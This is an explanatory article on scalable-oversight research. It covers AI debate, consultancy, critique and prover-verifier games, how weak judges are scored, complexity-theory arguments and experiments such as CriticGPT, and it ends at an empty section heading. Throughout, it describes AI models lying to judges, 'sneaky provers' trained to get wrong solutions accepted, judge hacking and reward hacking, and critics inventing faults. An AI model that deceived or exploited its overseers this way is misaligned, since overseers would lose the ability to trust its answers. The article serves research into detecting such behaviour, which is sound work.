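# Debate and explanation between stronger and weaker AI models: designs, results and open problems

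## How a weaker judge is meant to check a stronger model

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that looks for ways people or weaker AI models can supervise more capable models. It is needed because of how developers train large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model does the scoring. If the scorer can't tell good answers from bad ones, both methods reward answers that look right, whether or not they are right.

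In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, described how supervising a model gets harder as its task does. People can teach a model to label images by showing it labelled images. They cannot demonstrate a backflip in a robot's unfamiliar body, but they can see whether the robot has done one. For some tasks, people cannot reliably judge the result either, because they can read an answer and its explanation and still miss the flaw. The paper proposed training two models to argue against each other in front of a human judge, and this became the best-known proposal in the field. Other researchers think a weaker judge needs only a clear explanation or a list of faults, without a debate. A more sceptical group doubts that anyone can rely on either approach, since a model that can explain well can also mislead.

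Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, distinguish two uses for the judge's verdict. It can be a training signal that makes honesty the model's best policy, or a check that catches false answers while the model is in use. Irving and colleagues proposed debate for training, and expected that the trained model could then state its answer without a debate. The second use applies to ordinary users, who have a finished model and an argument they could not have written. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, ask what grounds such a user could have for accepting the model's claim.

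### The designs, on one disputed answer

Someone throws two fair dice. Given that at least one of them shows a six, what is the probability that both do? The answer is 1/11, because 11 of the 36 equally likely pairs contain a six and one of those is the double six. It is easy to answer 1/6 instead, by reasoning that one die is already a six and the other has a one in six chance of matching it. A strong model might find such questions easy when its judge, perhaps a small model or a person with a minute to spare, does not.

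In direct answering, the judge gets no help and picks 1/11 or 1/6 alone. This is the baseline, since a design that leaves the judge less accurate than this has done harm. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) call it the naive judge in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call it question answering without the article, because some of their questions are about an article that the judge does not see. For those questions, they also measure a ceiling by letting the judge read the whole article before answering.

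In plain RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), the strong model writes out a solution and the judge approves or rejects it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses this method as its baseline on competition-style maths problems. The judge reads the visible solution but not the model's private reasoning, and gives eight independent verdicts. The model's reward is the share of favourable verdicts. The judge rules only on the final answer, so a solution with nonsensical reasoning still counts as right if its answer is correct.

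*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a comparison for debate. The experimenters assign a consultant one of the two answers at random, and the consultant argues for it while the judge asks questions. Half the time, then, the judge hears a fluent case for the wrong answer, with no opponent to rebut it, and has to find the flaw by questioning. Michael and colleagues meant this to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a model has learned to sound truthful and will defend a falsehood. They doubled the consultant's word allowance so that the judge has as much to read per round as in a debate.

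Few people would choose to consult an expert who had been assigned a side at random. In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed letting the model pick its own side. The model chooses an answer and writes a justification, and its reward is the judge's estimate of the probability that the answer is right. After training, the model's choice is taken as the answer. The argument for this design is that training will push the model towards the truth wherever the truth is easier to defend. In the dice example, a model that knows the answer is 1/11 would argue for 1/11, unless it had learned that this judge finds 1/6 easier to believe.

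A commenter who had worked on the consultancy experiments defended assigning answers by coin toss. If the model chooses its answer and is right 90% of the time, a judge who always defers to it scores 90% without supervising it, and a comparison of methods would mostly measure how good the model is. When the assigned answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, anything the judge learns shows up in the score. Roger accepted this as a baseline for researchers debugging a debate method, but not for anyone asking how best to use an expert they distrust. Experimenters now often report both assigned and open consultancy. Kenton and colleagues (2024) got their open consultancy results from the assigned consultancies in which the answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly, rather than from a separate experiment.

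In critique, a second model points out what is wrong with the strong model's answer, and the judge reads both. Suppose the question is how likely it is that two dice both show a six, given that at least one does, and the strong model answers 1/6. The critic writes that the question does not say which die shows the six, and that only one of the eleven possible pairs containing a six is a double. A judge who could not have solved the problem can still check this by listing the pairs and counting them. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe a family of methods in which people supervise a model with a critic's help and then supervise the critic in the same way.

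In proposer-critic debate, a proposer and a critic compete over whether the proposer's answer is right. In the version by Kenton and colleagues (2026), the proposer's score is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's score is the rest. If six of the eight verdicts accept the answer, the proposer gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A longer version lets the proposer rebut the critique before the judge decides. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the critic agree with the proposer, and both can win or both can lose. A critic that had to object to every answer would have to invent a fault in a correct derivation of 1/11. They also test a short form in which the judge reads only the answer and the critic's opening statement.

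In two-sided debate, two models defend rival answers and a judge decides which debater wins. In the original game by Irving and colleagues, both models see the question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then picks the winner under an instruction such as rewarding whoever said "the most useful true thing", and one debater's gain is the other's loss. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The rules of the original game don't require the debaters to disagree, so both may open with the same answer.

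Most experiments force the debaters to disagree by assigning one the right answer and the other a wrong one. In Khan and colleagues' set-up, the debate lasts three rounds, and in each round the debaters write simultaneously and see only the earlier rounds. A debater has 150 words per round and a consultant 300, so both formats total 900 words. Khan and colleagues also run an interactive version in which the judge can question the debaters between rounds. Kenton and colleagues (2024) add open debate, where one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway and its opponent has to argue for the other. This is closer to how a developer would use debate in training, where the aim is to catch the model's own errors.

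Prover-verifier games train a strong model to write solutions that a weak reader can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, train a large model, the prover, in two roles. As a helpful prover, it tries to write correct solutions that convince a small model, the verifier. As a sneaky prover, it tries to convince the verifier with incorrect ones. The reward depends first on whether the solution fits the role, so a sneaky prover gets less reward for a correct solution than for an incorrect one with a clumsy argument. Among solutions that fit the role, more convincing ones get more reward. Training alternates between the verifier, which learns to tell correct from incorrect solutions using those from earlier rounds, and the prover, which learns to convince the new verifier.

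Ideally, a prover-verifier game is complete, meaning that the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier accepts every solution. It is also sound, meaning that no prover of the same model family can get an incorrect solution accepted. Neural networks will not reach either ideal exactly, so Kirchner and colleagues settle for approximations. The verifier sees one solution at a time, as a judge in consultancy does, and its training needs an answer key, which debate is supposed to do without. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) divides the prover's work between a solver that only has to be right and a translator that rewrites the solution in checkable form. Zhang and colleagues apply the prover and verifier roles to a person reviewing one finished answer. The reviewer repeatedly asks for details and checks them, rejects the claim at the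 first failed check, and accepts it only once the passed checks add up to a threshold fixed beforehand.

In this literature, "debate" can also mean a method in which several copies of a model each answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own, and often finish with a majority vote. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) and work that builds on it use this method. The copies are equals and share a goal. No copy has to defend an answer it would reject, and no weaker judge decides the outcome. If most copies answer 1/6, the vote returns 1/6. This method aims to make a group of models more accurate, whereas judged debate aims to let a judge less able than the debaters reach the right verdict. Judged debate can also use voting, but among the judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026)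 describes panels of three to seven judges who vote independently or deliberate first.

### How experimenters make the judge weaker

An experiment on oversight needs a judge who is at a disadvantage to the debaters, and how researchers create that disadvantage limits what they can conclude from the result.

The most common method in the early studies was to create an information gap by hiding the evidence from the judge. Michael and colleagues used hard comprehension questions about science-fiction stories averaging about 6,300 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Only the debaters read the story, but they could show the judge short excerpts, which the software marked as genuine quotations. Together, the two debaters could quote at most about 1.8% of an average story per round. General knowledge is little help to the judge because the stories are fiction. The drawback is that debaters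 in this set-up help partly by finding passages, and a judge might benefit a good deal from that without getting any better at checking an argument.

In the dice question, the judge sees all the text the debaters see and still gets the answer wrong, so the gap is in capability. Experimenters usually create this gap by choosing a smaller model as judge. Elasky and colleagues confirm it by first having each model solve the problems alone. In the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues (2026), the model in training starts slightly weaker than the judge and soon overtakes it, which imitates a developer using last year's model to supervise this year's.

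A simpler way is to keep the same kind of judge and withhold something from it. On school maths problems, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave a calculator only to the stronger side. Kenton and colleagues (2024) let debaters reason privately before they write, while by default the judge has to answer at once. Time limits can restrict human judges in a similar way. Bowman and colleagues allowed five minutes for questions on a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Experimenters sometimes limit the stronger side instead. Kenton and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues that capped the debating model's private reasoning at 768 tokens, and think the cap was there because the model already solved nearly all of the problems, which left little for training to improve.

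A debater can also have different goals from the judge. Present models mostly give the answer they think correct, so researchers have to create the dishonest case by assigning a debater the false answer, rewarding a sneaky prover for wrong solutions, or instructing a model to mislead. This assumes, as Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge, that today's models imitate a misaligned model (one whose aims differ from those its developers intended) reasonably well when told to. Kenton and colleagues (2024) give some reason to doubt this, noting that their debaters had been through RLHF that favoured honesty, which may make them poor liars. Testing a method for catching lies on poor liars makes it look more effective than it is.

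All of these experiments need a way to check the judge, because if the judge is the best authority available, nobody can tell when the verdict is wrong. Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, built on a proposal by Ajeya Cotra called sandwiching. The researchers pick a task on which the model already does better than ordinary people but worse than specialists. The ordinary people then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the specialists, who only grade the outcome at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give sound medical advice without consulting doctors or the medical literature, and doctors then assess the advice.

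Sandwiching assumes that the model has an ability it is not using. Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as some extra training on good examples, would make it perform well, and misaligned if it is capable but performs badly when simply asked. The non-experts' job is to close the gap between what the model can do and what it does when asked. If a technique lets them do this repeatedly, and on the first attempt, that is some reason to trust it later on tasks that no specialist can grade.

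Their own experiment relaxed the scheme by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using an answer key in place of the specialists. Most debate experiments also replace the ordinary people with a small model. This is cheaper and faster, but it leaves open whether people would judge as the small model does.

### Scoring the judge

In the approve-or-reject format, suppose a strong model has answered 100 problems, 70 of them correctly. A judge can approve a right answer (a true positive, TP), approve a wrong one (a false positive, FP), reject a wrong one (a true negative, TN) or reject a right one (a false negative, FN). Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts, (TP + TN) / 100. Its defect is that a judge who approves everything without reading scores 70%.

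Macro-F1 corrects for this by scoring the judge separately on right and wrong answers and taking the unweighted average of the two scores. The F1 score for right answers is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and the score for wrong answers uses TN in place of TP. The judge who approves everything gets 0.82 on right answers and 0 on wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.41.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the verdicts track the truth, from −1 for total disagreement through 0 for no relation to +1 for perfect agreement:

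$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{A \cdot B \cdot R \cdot W}}$$

The judge approves A answers and rejects B, and of these same answers R are right and W are wrong. If the judge approves everything, B is zero, so the denominator of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is zero and the score is set to 0 by convention. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend the MCC because it is high only when the judge does well on all four counts: right answers approved, right answers rejected, wrong answers approved and wrong answers rejected.

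The table compares that judge with three others. A discriminating judge approves 60 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, so its MCC is (60 × 20 − 10 × 10) / 2,100, or 0.52.

| Judge | Right answers approved (of 70) | Wrong answers approved (of 30) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | MCC | Proposer's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 70 | 30 | 70% | 0.41 | 0 | 100% |
| Tosses a coin | 35 | 15 | 50% | 0.48 | 0 | 50% |
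| Discriminating | 60 | 10 | 80% | 0.76 | 0.52 | 70% |
| Cautious | 42 | 0 | 72% | 0.72 | 0.56 | 42% |

The measures do not always rank judges the same way. The cautious judge scores lower than the discriminating one on accuracy and macro-F1 but higher on MCC. Which judge a developer should prefer depends on how much harm each type of error does. Elasky and colleagues observe that in training, a false approval reinforces flawed reasoning, while a false rejection only withholds a reward.

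The last column shows the win rate, the share of cases in which the judge sides with a given party. Researchers can compute it without knowing the correct answers, and it is roughly what a model is trained to increase. On its own, it doesn't show whether a judge is good, since the judge that approves everything gives the highest win rate in the table. Kenton and colleagues (2026) therefore track win rate and MCC together. If the model's reward rises while the judge's MCC falls, the model is learning to exploit the judge's errors, which is known as judge hacking.

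In two-sided debates, the win rate also measures persuasiveness. Because some answers are easier to defend than others, Khan and colleagues have each pair of debaters argue every question twice with the sides swapped, and average the results. From many such pairings they compute Elo ratings, as in chess. A debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 64% of the time, and one rated 400 points above should win about 91% of the time. Accuracy is easier to interpret in this format, since one of the two answers is always right and guessing yields 50%. In consultancy, a judge who believes every consultant also scores exactly 50% if a consultant argues for each answer in turn.

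Some experiments ask the judge for a probability. Michael and colleagues score their human judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, less 0.05 for each extra round. Before the deduction, a judge who gives the right answer 50% scores −1, and one who gives it 80% scores about −0.32. Another round is worthwhile only if the judge expects to learn enough from it to offset the 0.05 deduction.

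Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object to scoring only the judge, since what matters in training is whether the model does better by telling the truth. Their agent score difference is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives the true answer when the model argues for it, minus the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives the false answer when the model argues for the false answer. If a judge believes an honest model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29 in natural logarithms. A judge who believes whatever the model asserts can be very accurate when the model is honest, but the difference is zero because the model would do just as well by lying.

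## The case for debate

The case for debate rests on a conjecture by Irving and colleagues that, in a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the judge only has to recognise which debater has been caught in a lie, and need not be able to answer the question or even follow the whole argument for the answer. Irving and colleagues treat the conjecture as something to test in each new setting, but they also give reasons to expect it to hold, and a sceptic can doubt each reason separately.

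### Why a lie should lose

Debate is a zero-sum game, so a debater who says something false gives the opponent a chance to win by exposing it. Irving and colleagues considered relaxing the zero-sum rule by rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, but concluded that this would make things worse. Nobody has a definition of honesty that a training program could apply, so the reward would go to pairs that sounded honest, and two models could earn it by agreeing on a consistent set of falsehoods.

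Bob also has to be able to find the falsehood. A person checking a superhuman model often can't, but a copy of the same model might. If Alice were much stronger than Bob, she could tell lies he couldn't refute, and the argument for debate would fail. Self-play, the method used to train the strongest Go programs, keeps the opponents evenly matched as they improve because one network plays both sides. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater see the other's activations (the numbers a network computes internally), which should make a deliberate lie easy to detect, though not always easy to prove to the judge.

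The rules then make Bob's job easier than Alice's. Her case for a wrong answer may have fifty parts, and she must be ready to defend any part he attacks, while he needs to refute only one. In human debating competitions, by contrast, a speaker loses marks for leaving an opponent's point unanswered.

A debater who lies must also keep the story consistent. Irving and colleagues played a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat and argue before a judge who cannot see it. Each may reveal one pixel. Alice says that a small patch is the cat's green eye. Bob, who must claim the animal is a dog, says that it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would show green above or below the patch too. Each excuse commits Bob to more facts that Alice can check, until they disagree about a single pixel and she reveals it. The honest player tended to win, even though Irving and colleagues usually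 limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar. They kept no formal score, so the evidence is anecdotal.

Finally, the judge must be able to settle the small claim on which the debate ends. A Go novice cannot tell whether a professional's move was good, but can count the score when the game is over. AlphaZero became superhuman at Go by training on the outcomes of finished games. Supporters of debate hope that a person can train a model in the same way by settling the last small dispute. If Alice expects to lose whenever she lies, she does best to open with the truth, and Bob then gains nothing by disputing it.

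### Checking one step out of 1,024

Suppose Alice has to report the balance of an account after 1,024 transactions. The true balance is £9,300, but she reports £9,400. The judge has time to check only one transaction.

Alice must now state the balance after transaction 512. If she gives the true figure, she must add her extra £100 somewhere in the second half. If she gives a false one, there is an error in the first half. Bob knows the real figures, so he disputes a half that contains an error, and Alice has to state the balance at its midpoint. Further lies don't help her, because the two of them always agree on the balance at the start of the disputed stretch and disagree on the balance at its end, so at least one of her additions in between must be wrong.

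Suppose Alice added the extra £100 at transaction 645. Bob narrows the dispute to transactions 513 to 1,024, then 513 to 768, then 641 to 768. Each round halves the stretch in dispute, so ten rounds reduce the 1,024 transactions to one. Both now accept that the account held £6,210 before transaction 645. The bank's record shows a deposit of £40, but Alice claims a new balance of £6,350. The judge adds £40 to £6,210, gets £6,250 and rules for Bob. If Alice had given the correct balance of £9,300 at the outset, Bob would have ended at a correct line whichever stretch he disputed.

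Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one round, so a million transactions need about twenty rounds and a billion about thirty. Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count the primes below a large number and to check a long simulation in which each step follows from the previous one by a fixed rule. In the prime-counting debate, the judge ends by testing one number. In each case the judge needs some evidence that neither debater can forge, which in the transaction example is the bank's record.

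### What a limited checker can verify

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, gives this argument a mathematical form. A computer program that runs in polynomial time replaces the human judge. Its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. A running time of 2ⁿ, which doubles with each extra symbol, far exceeds this limit. At *n* = 100, it is already about 10³⁰ steps.

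The problems that such a checker can solve alone form the class P. With a written proof from one prover, who may be dishonest, the checker can handle the larger class NP. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard example of deciding whether any choice of true and false values for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. With many variables, finding such a choice may take an enormous search, but the checker can quickly confirm one that the prover writes down. Irving and colleagues compare P to training a model on examples that people can produce, and NP to rewarding a model for answers that people can only recognise as good.

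Suppose instead that the claim is about every possibility at once, such as "Alaska is the best place for your holiday". One example cannot prove it. But let Bob name any place he thinks better, and let the judge compare the two. If Alice has named anything other than the best destination, Bob can win, so she has to name the best. The judge has compared one pair of places and has learned something about all of them. In symbols, Alice wins if

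$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q, x, y) = 1$$

which means that for the question *q* there is an answer *x* such that, whatever reply *y* Bob makes, the judge *H* accepts Alice's side. Further turns add further layers. Bob says Bali, Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes two weeks. Irving and colleagues show that if the number of turns may grow polynomially with the question's length, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

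PSPACE contains all of NP, and theorists believe, but have not proved, that it is much larger. A machine with *n* bits of memory can pass through 2ⁿ states, so its calculation may have 2ⁿ steps, too many to write out as a proof. If each round of a debate halves the part of the calculation in dispute, *n* rounds narrow it to a single step. A debate of 100 turns with two options per turn can go 2¹⁰⁰ ways, and the right answer may depend on all of them. The judge sees only one of these paths, but that path is informative because each side chose its moves to win, much as one game between two Go professionals is evidence of who is better.

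One objection to this case for an opponent is the theorem IP = PSPACE, which shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of anything in PSPACE, provided the checker can ask random questions and tolerate a tiny chance of error. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains why the second prover still matters. The single-prover method needs an exact mathematical definition of the problem, and the theorem is false in general when some steps depend on a black box, which returns answers but has no known formula. Human judgement is a black box in this sense, and competing provers still work when steps depend on one. I know of no stronger theoretical reason for preferring two debaters to one well-questioned adviser. Theorists were studying rival provers before AI debate, under various names since 1981, as *Avoiding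 Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) recounts.

### The idealisations

Irving and colleagues describe this as only an analogy. Their judge is slow but never makes mistakes. Their debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and each step of the calculation has exactly one correct result.

Unlimited computing power is a large assumption, but Bob needs to know the true state at the midpoint of a very long calculation to pick the wrong half. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) removed this assumption for many problems. In their simplest protocol, Alice writes out all her working, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks that step. The honest debater does little more work than solving the problem directly would take, even against a liar with unlimited time. The number of questions put to a human stays constant however long the working is. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated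 Arguments* gives the example of a model reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Dozens of its steps may be judgements such as "this trial has no clear methodological flaw", but a person rules only on the one Bob disputes.

Irving and colleagues also left unsolved how to handle random events. If a simulation includes them, a dishonest Alice can choose their outcomes so that every step looks plausible but the final result is very improbable. In the 2023 protocol, Alice has to state a probability for each uncertain step, the two debaters jointly toss a coin with those odds, and Bob may challenge the probability.

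This still requires reasoning that a careful person could judge step by step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues that a translation into human-sized steps should exist, because human judgement and the model's reasoning are both computations, but acknowledges that it may be far too long to write out. If the debaters instead break a problem into subproblems, neither may be able to find the faulty one, which is called the obfuscated arguments problem. Later protocols address this problem under extra conditions. In the latest, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, provided that small errors in parts of the argument do not affect the whole too much.

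Lechner and colleagues raise a different objection, that training may not find a winning strategy for the honest side even if one exists. In their model, the debaters do not know the judge's standards and have to learn them one verdict at a time. On some problems, a learner with a perfect judge need make only *d* mistakes, but *k* wrong verdicts force it to make at least on the order of *d* times *k*. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, the error rate can fall to about the rate of bad labels, but in a debate it may stay several times higher.

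### How much the judge has to read

Supporters also argue that debate saves human time. Robert Moses, a New York official, drafted laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power, and the legislators who sponsored them did not realise it. If a model drafted laws, expert lawyers would have to read every draft in full to be sure it had not hidden a similar phrase. With debate, a second model of equal skill could point the phrase out to them.

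Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure how much a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. They treat a question as a string of *n* bits with a yes-or-no answer. One debater argues for yes and the other for no, and the judge may read any bits of the question or the transcript, choosing each based on those already read. The debate query complexity (DQC) of a problem is the smallest number of bits the judge must be allowed to read so that the honest debater can always force the right verdict. DQC does not count the length of the transcript or the debaters' own work.

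To keep the number low, they use a form of cross-examination. A yes-or-no calculation can run on a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs, or accepts her working. If the circuit has *s* gates, the judge reads log₂ *s* bits to learn which gate Bob means, then three more for that gate's two inputs and its output:

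$$\text{DQC} \le \log_2 s + 3$$

For 1,024 gates that comes to 13 bits. The ten rounds of halving have become one very long statement and one objection.

The main theorem applies the same trick to the judging. In a debate on a PSPACE problem, deciding who won is itself a calculation whose size is polynomial in *n*. So Alice can write out that calculation too, and Bob can dispute one gate of it. The logarithm of a power of *n* is just a multiple of log *n* (log *n*³ is 3 log *n*), which means that every PSPACE problem needs only about log *n* bits, up to a constant factor. The converse also holds:

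$$\text{PSPACE/poly} = \{f : \text{DQC}(f) \le O(\log n)\}$$

The "/poly" means that the judge may also hold a polynomial-size table of hints for each question length. Better rules cannot greatly reduce the number of bits the judge must read. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing where to look as it goes, can reach at most about 2^ℓ different places. If each of the question's *n* bits can affect the answer, the judge must therefore read at least log₂ *n* bits.

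Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that the judge reads about 20 bits for a question of a million bits, however hard the problem, but 20 is only the minimum (log₂ of a million). Their upper bound is 23 bits if the calculation being checked has a million gates and 43 if it has a trillion. Still, doubling the size of the calculation adds only one bit to the judge's reading.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to people. Someone ruling on a disputed clause needs its context, which is much more than three bits. The theorem also assumes all-powerful debaters again, which the 2023 work did not need, and the paper proposing it lists as an open question whether debates between real language models scale even roughly this way.

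### The digit experiment of 2018

Language models were too weak at the time for Irving and colleagues to test debate in words, so they used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and let the debaters see more than the judge. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only four or six of the lit pixels in each picture. The researchers trained it beforehand on randomly chosen pixels and then kept it fixed.

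Two players saw the whole picture. One named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing a lit pixel. The judge then chose whichever of the two digits better fitted the revealed pixels. Both players were search programs, not trained models. They tried 10,000 continuations before every move and could consult the judge freely. To make the test harder for the honest player, the experimenters let the liar try all nine wrong digits on each picture and counted a win if any of them succeeded. In a second version, the liar did not have to name a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one.

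| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy, random pixels | Honest player's wins, lie named in advance | Honest player's wins, lie not named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

Making the liar commit to one wrong digit raised the judge's accuracy by about 25 percentage points with four pixels and 14 with six. Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because the players could reveal only lit pixels. An honest player therefore could not show the judge an unlit pixel where an 8 would have a lit one.

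The result supports the conjecture, but in a favorable setting. The debaters could not show the judge false pixels, and the judge lacked information rather than the ability to reason about it. The experiment compared debate with showing the judge random pixels, so it doesn't separate the benefit of an opponent from that of choosing informative pixels. Consultancy, in which one model argues without an opponent, would have been a better control.

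### What supporters should expect from experiments

If the case for debate is right, a judge should answer more accurately after a debate than after consultancy or when answering alone. Lying should be harder for debaters who must commit to a claim early, as in the digit game. A large gap in skill between the debaters should reduce the benefit of debate.

The boldest prediction is that judges should become more accurate if both debaters become more persuasive, because the honest side has more true material to work with. Irving and colleagues admit that training a powerful AI to be convincing sounds dangerous. An experiment in which skilled liars gained more from practice than skilled truth-tellers would be strong evidence against their argument.

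*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) adds that the outcome should depend on the judge. Debate should improve the judgment of someone who can follow an argument and drop a bias once it is pointed out, but worsen the judgment of someone who welcomes flattering evidence. The paper suggests, as an intuition, that debate works above some threshold of judge ability and fails below it. This makes the theory harder to refute, since a supporter can always blame a failure on a judge below the threshold. The paper proposes experiments in which people play all the roles, to learn whether human judges are above the threshold without waiting for better models.

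Irving and colleagues also propose asking judges for their opinion after each statement. The opinion should settle as the debate goes on, and if each new statement still changes it at the end, the method has failed. On this view, debate should help most when a dispute can end in something the judge can check, such as a quotation or a line of arithmetic, and least when it ends in a concept the judge has never encountered.

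## The case for explanation without an opponent

In a two-sided debate between rival answers, at least one model has to defend a wrong one. People who prefer explanation without an opponent consider this wasteful, because the judge reads twice as much and half of it may argue for something false. Both debaters also benefit from whatever persuades the judge, whether evidence or rhetoric. Instead, the strong model can show its work so that the judge can check it, or a second model can look for faults in it. If two models disagree, they can try to find out together which of them went wrong. Like debate, this approach relies on errors being easier to recognise than to avoid.

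### Critics that point out faults

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to criticise summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*). Each summary covered one aspect of a passage. In one passage, the narrator describes a quiet king who turns out to be Steve from the video game Minecraft. The model's summary of the setting described a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting is a video game. The same model wrote the summaries and the critiques, so the critic was as capable as the writer.

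The researchers then asked people to list every fault they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight model-written critiques that they could adopt, edit or ignore. People who saw critiques found about 50% more faults in roughly the same time. They found at least one fault in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for people working alone, and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6.

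To test whether people simply accept any complaint they read, Saunders and colleagues had writers plant a hard-to-detect flaw in some summaries and record what it was. Readers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with help. The writers judged 71% of the assisted readers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unaided readers', so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest.

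*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. In one test, a user wanted a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with that text. CriticGPT found that a folder with a similar name would also pass the check.

To train the critic on code with known faults, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers, describe each bug as a code reviewer would, and confirm that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to score well on that model. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.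 McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because raters agreed less about which critique was better when they hadn't been told what was wrong with the code.

The critic was compared with experienced reviewers, who had a median of five years of Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Raters preferred the model's critique to the human one 63% of the time for errors ChatGPT had made itself, and more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to people writing shorter reviews, and secondarily to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge of particular software libraries.

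They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. Second reviewers without critiques marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the reviewers with critiques saw only answers the critic had flagged. Still, most of these tasks did not involve code, although the critic had trained almost entirely on code.

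### Faults that do not exist

A critic can also report faults that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques making more claims were more likely to catch the real bug, but also more likely to contain trivial complaints and invented bugs. They could adjust this balance without retraining. For each answer, their system wrote 28 candidate critiques, scored each by its predicted quality plus a bonus for every passage it commented on, and chose the one with the highest score. A larger bonus gave longer critiques with more real bugs and more invented ones. Nobody knows which bonus is best for training, because finding out would take a separate round of RLHF for each.

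Contractors who started from the critic's draft often deleted comments and seldom added any. Their reviews were more complete than those of people working alone and contained fewer invented bugs than the critic's own, though McAleese and colleagues still described the rate of invented bugs as quite high. These contractors could run the code and look things up, so they could throw out false complaints. A judge who can't tell a real flaw from an invented one may reject a correct answer.

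Most experiments record only the judge's verdict, so they would not reveal how often judges are right for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, with experts' notes on where the flawed ones go wrong. Researchers can use these to test whether a judge or critic finds the actual error. In some coding items, an argument correctly classifies a program as right or wrong but misidentifies the fault, and the model under test has to explain what is wrong with the argument.

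It is debatable whether a critic counts as an opponent. CriticGPT was rewarded according to a prediction of how contractors would rate its critique, so it did not gain when a judge rejected the answer. In proposer-critic debate, the critic does compete with the proposer, and Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gives most of the benefit of a longer debate.

### Solutions that a small model can check

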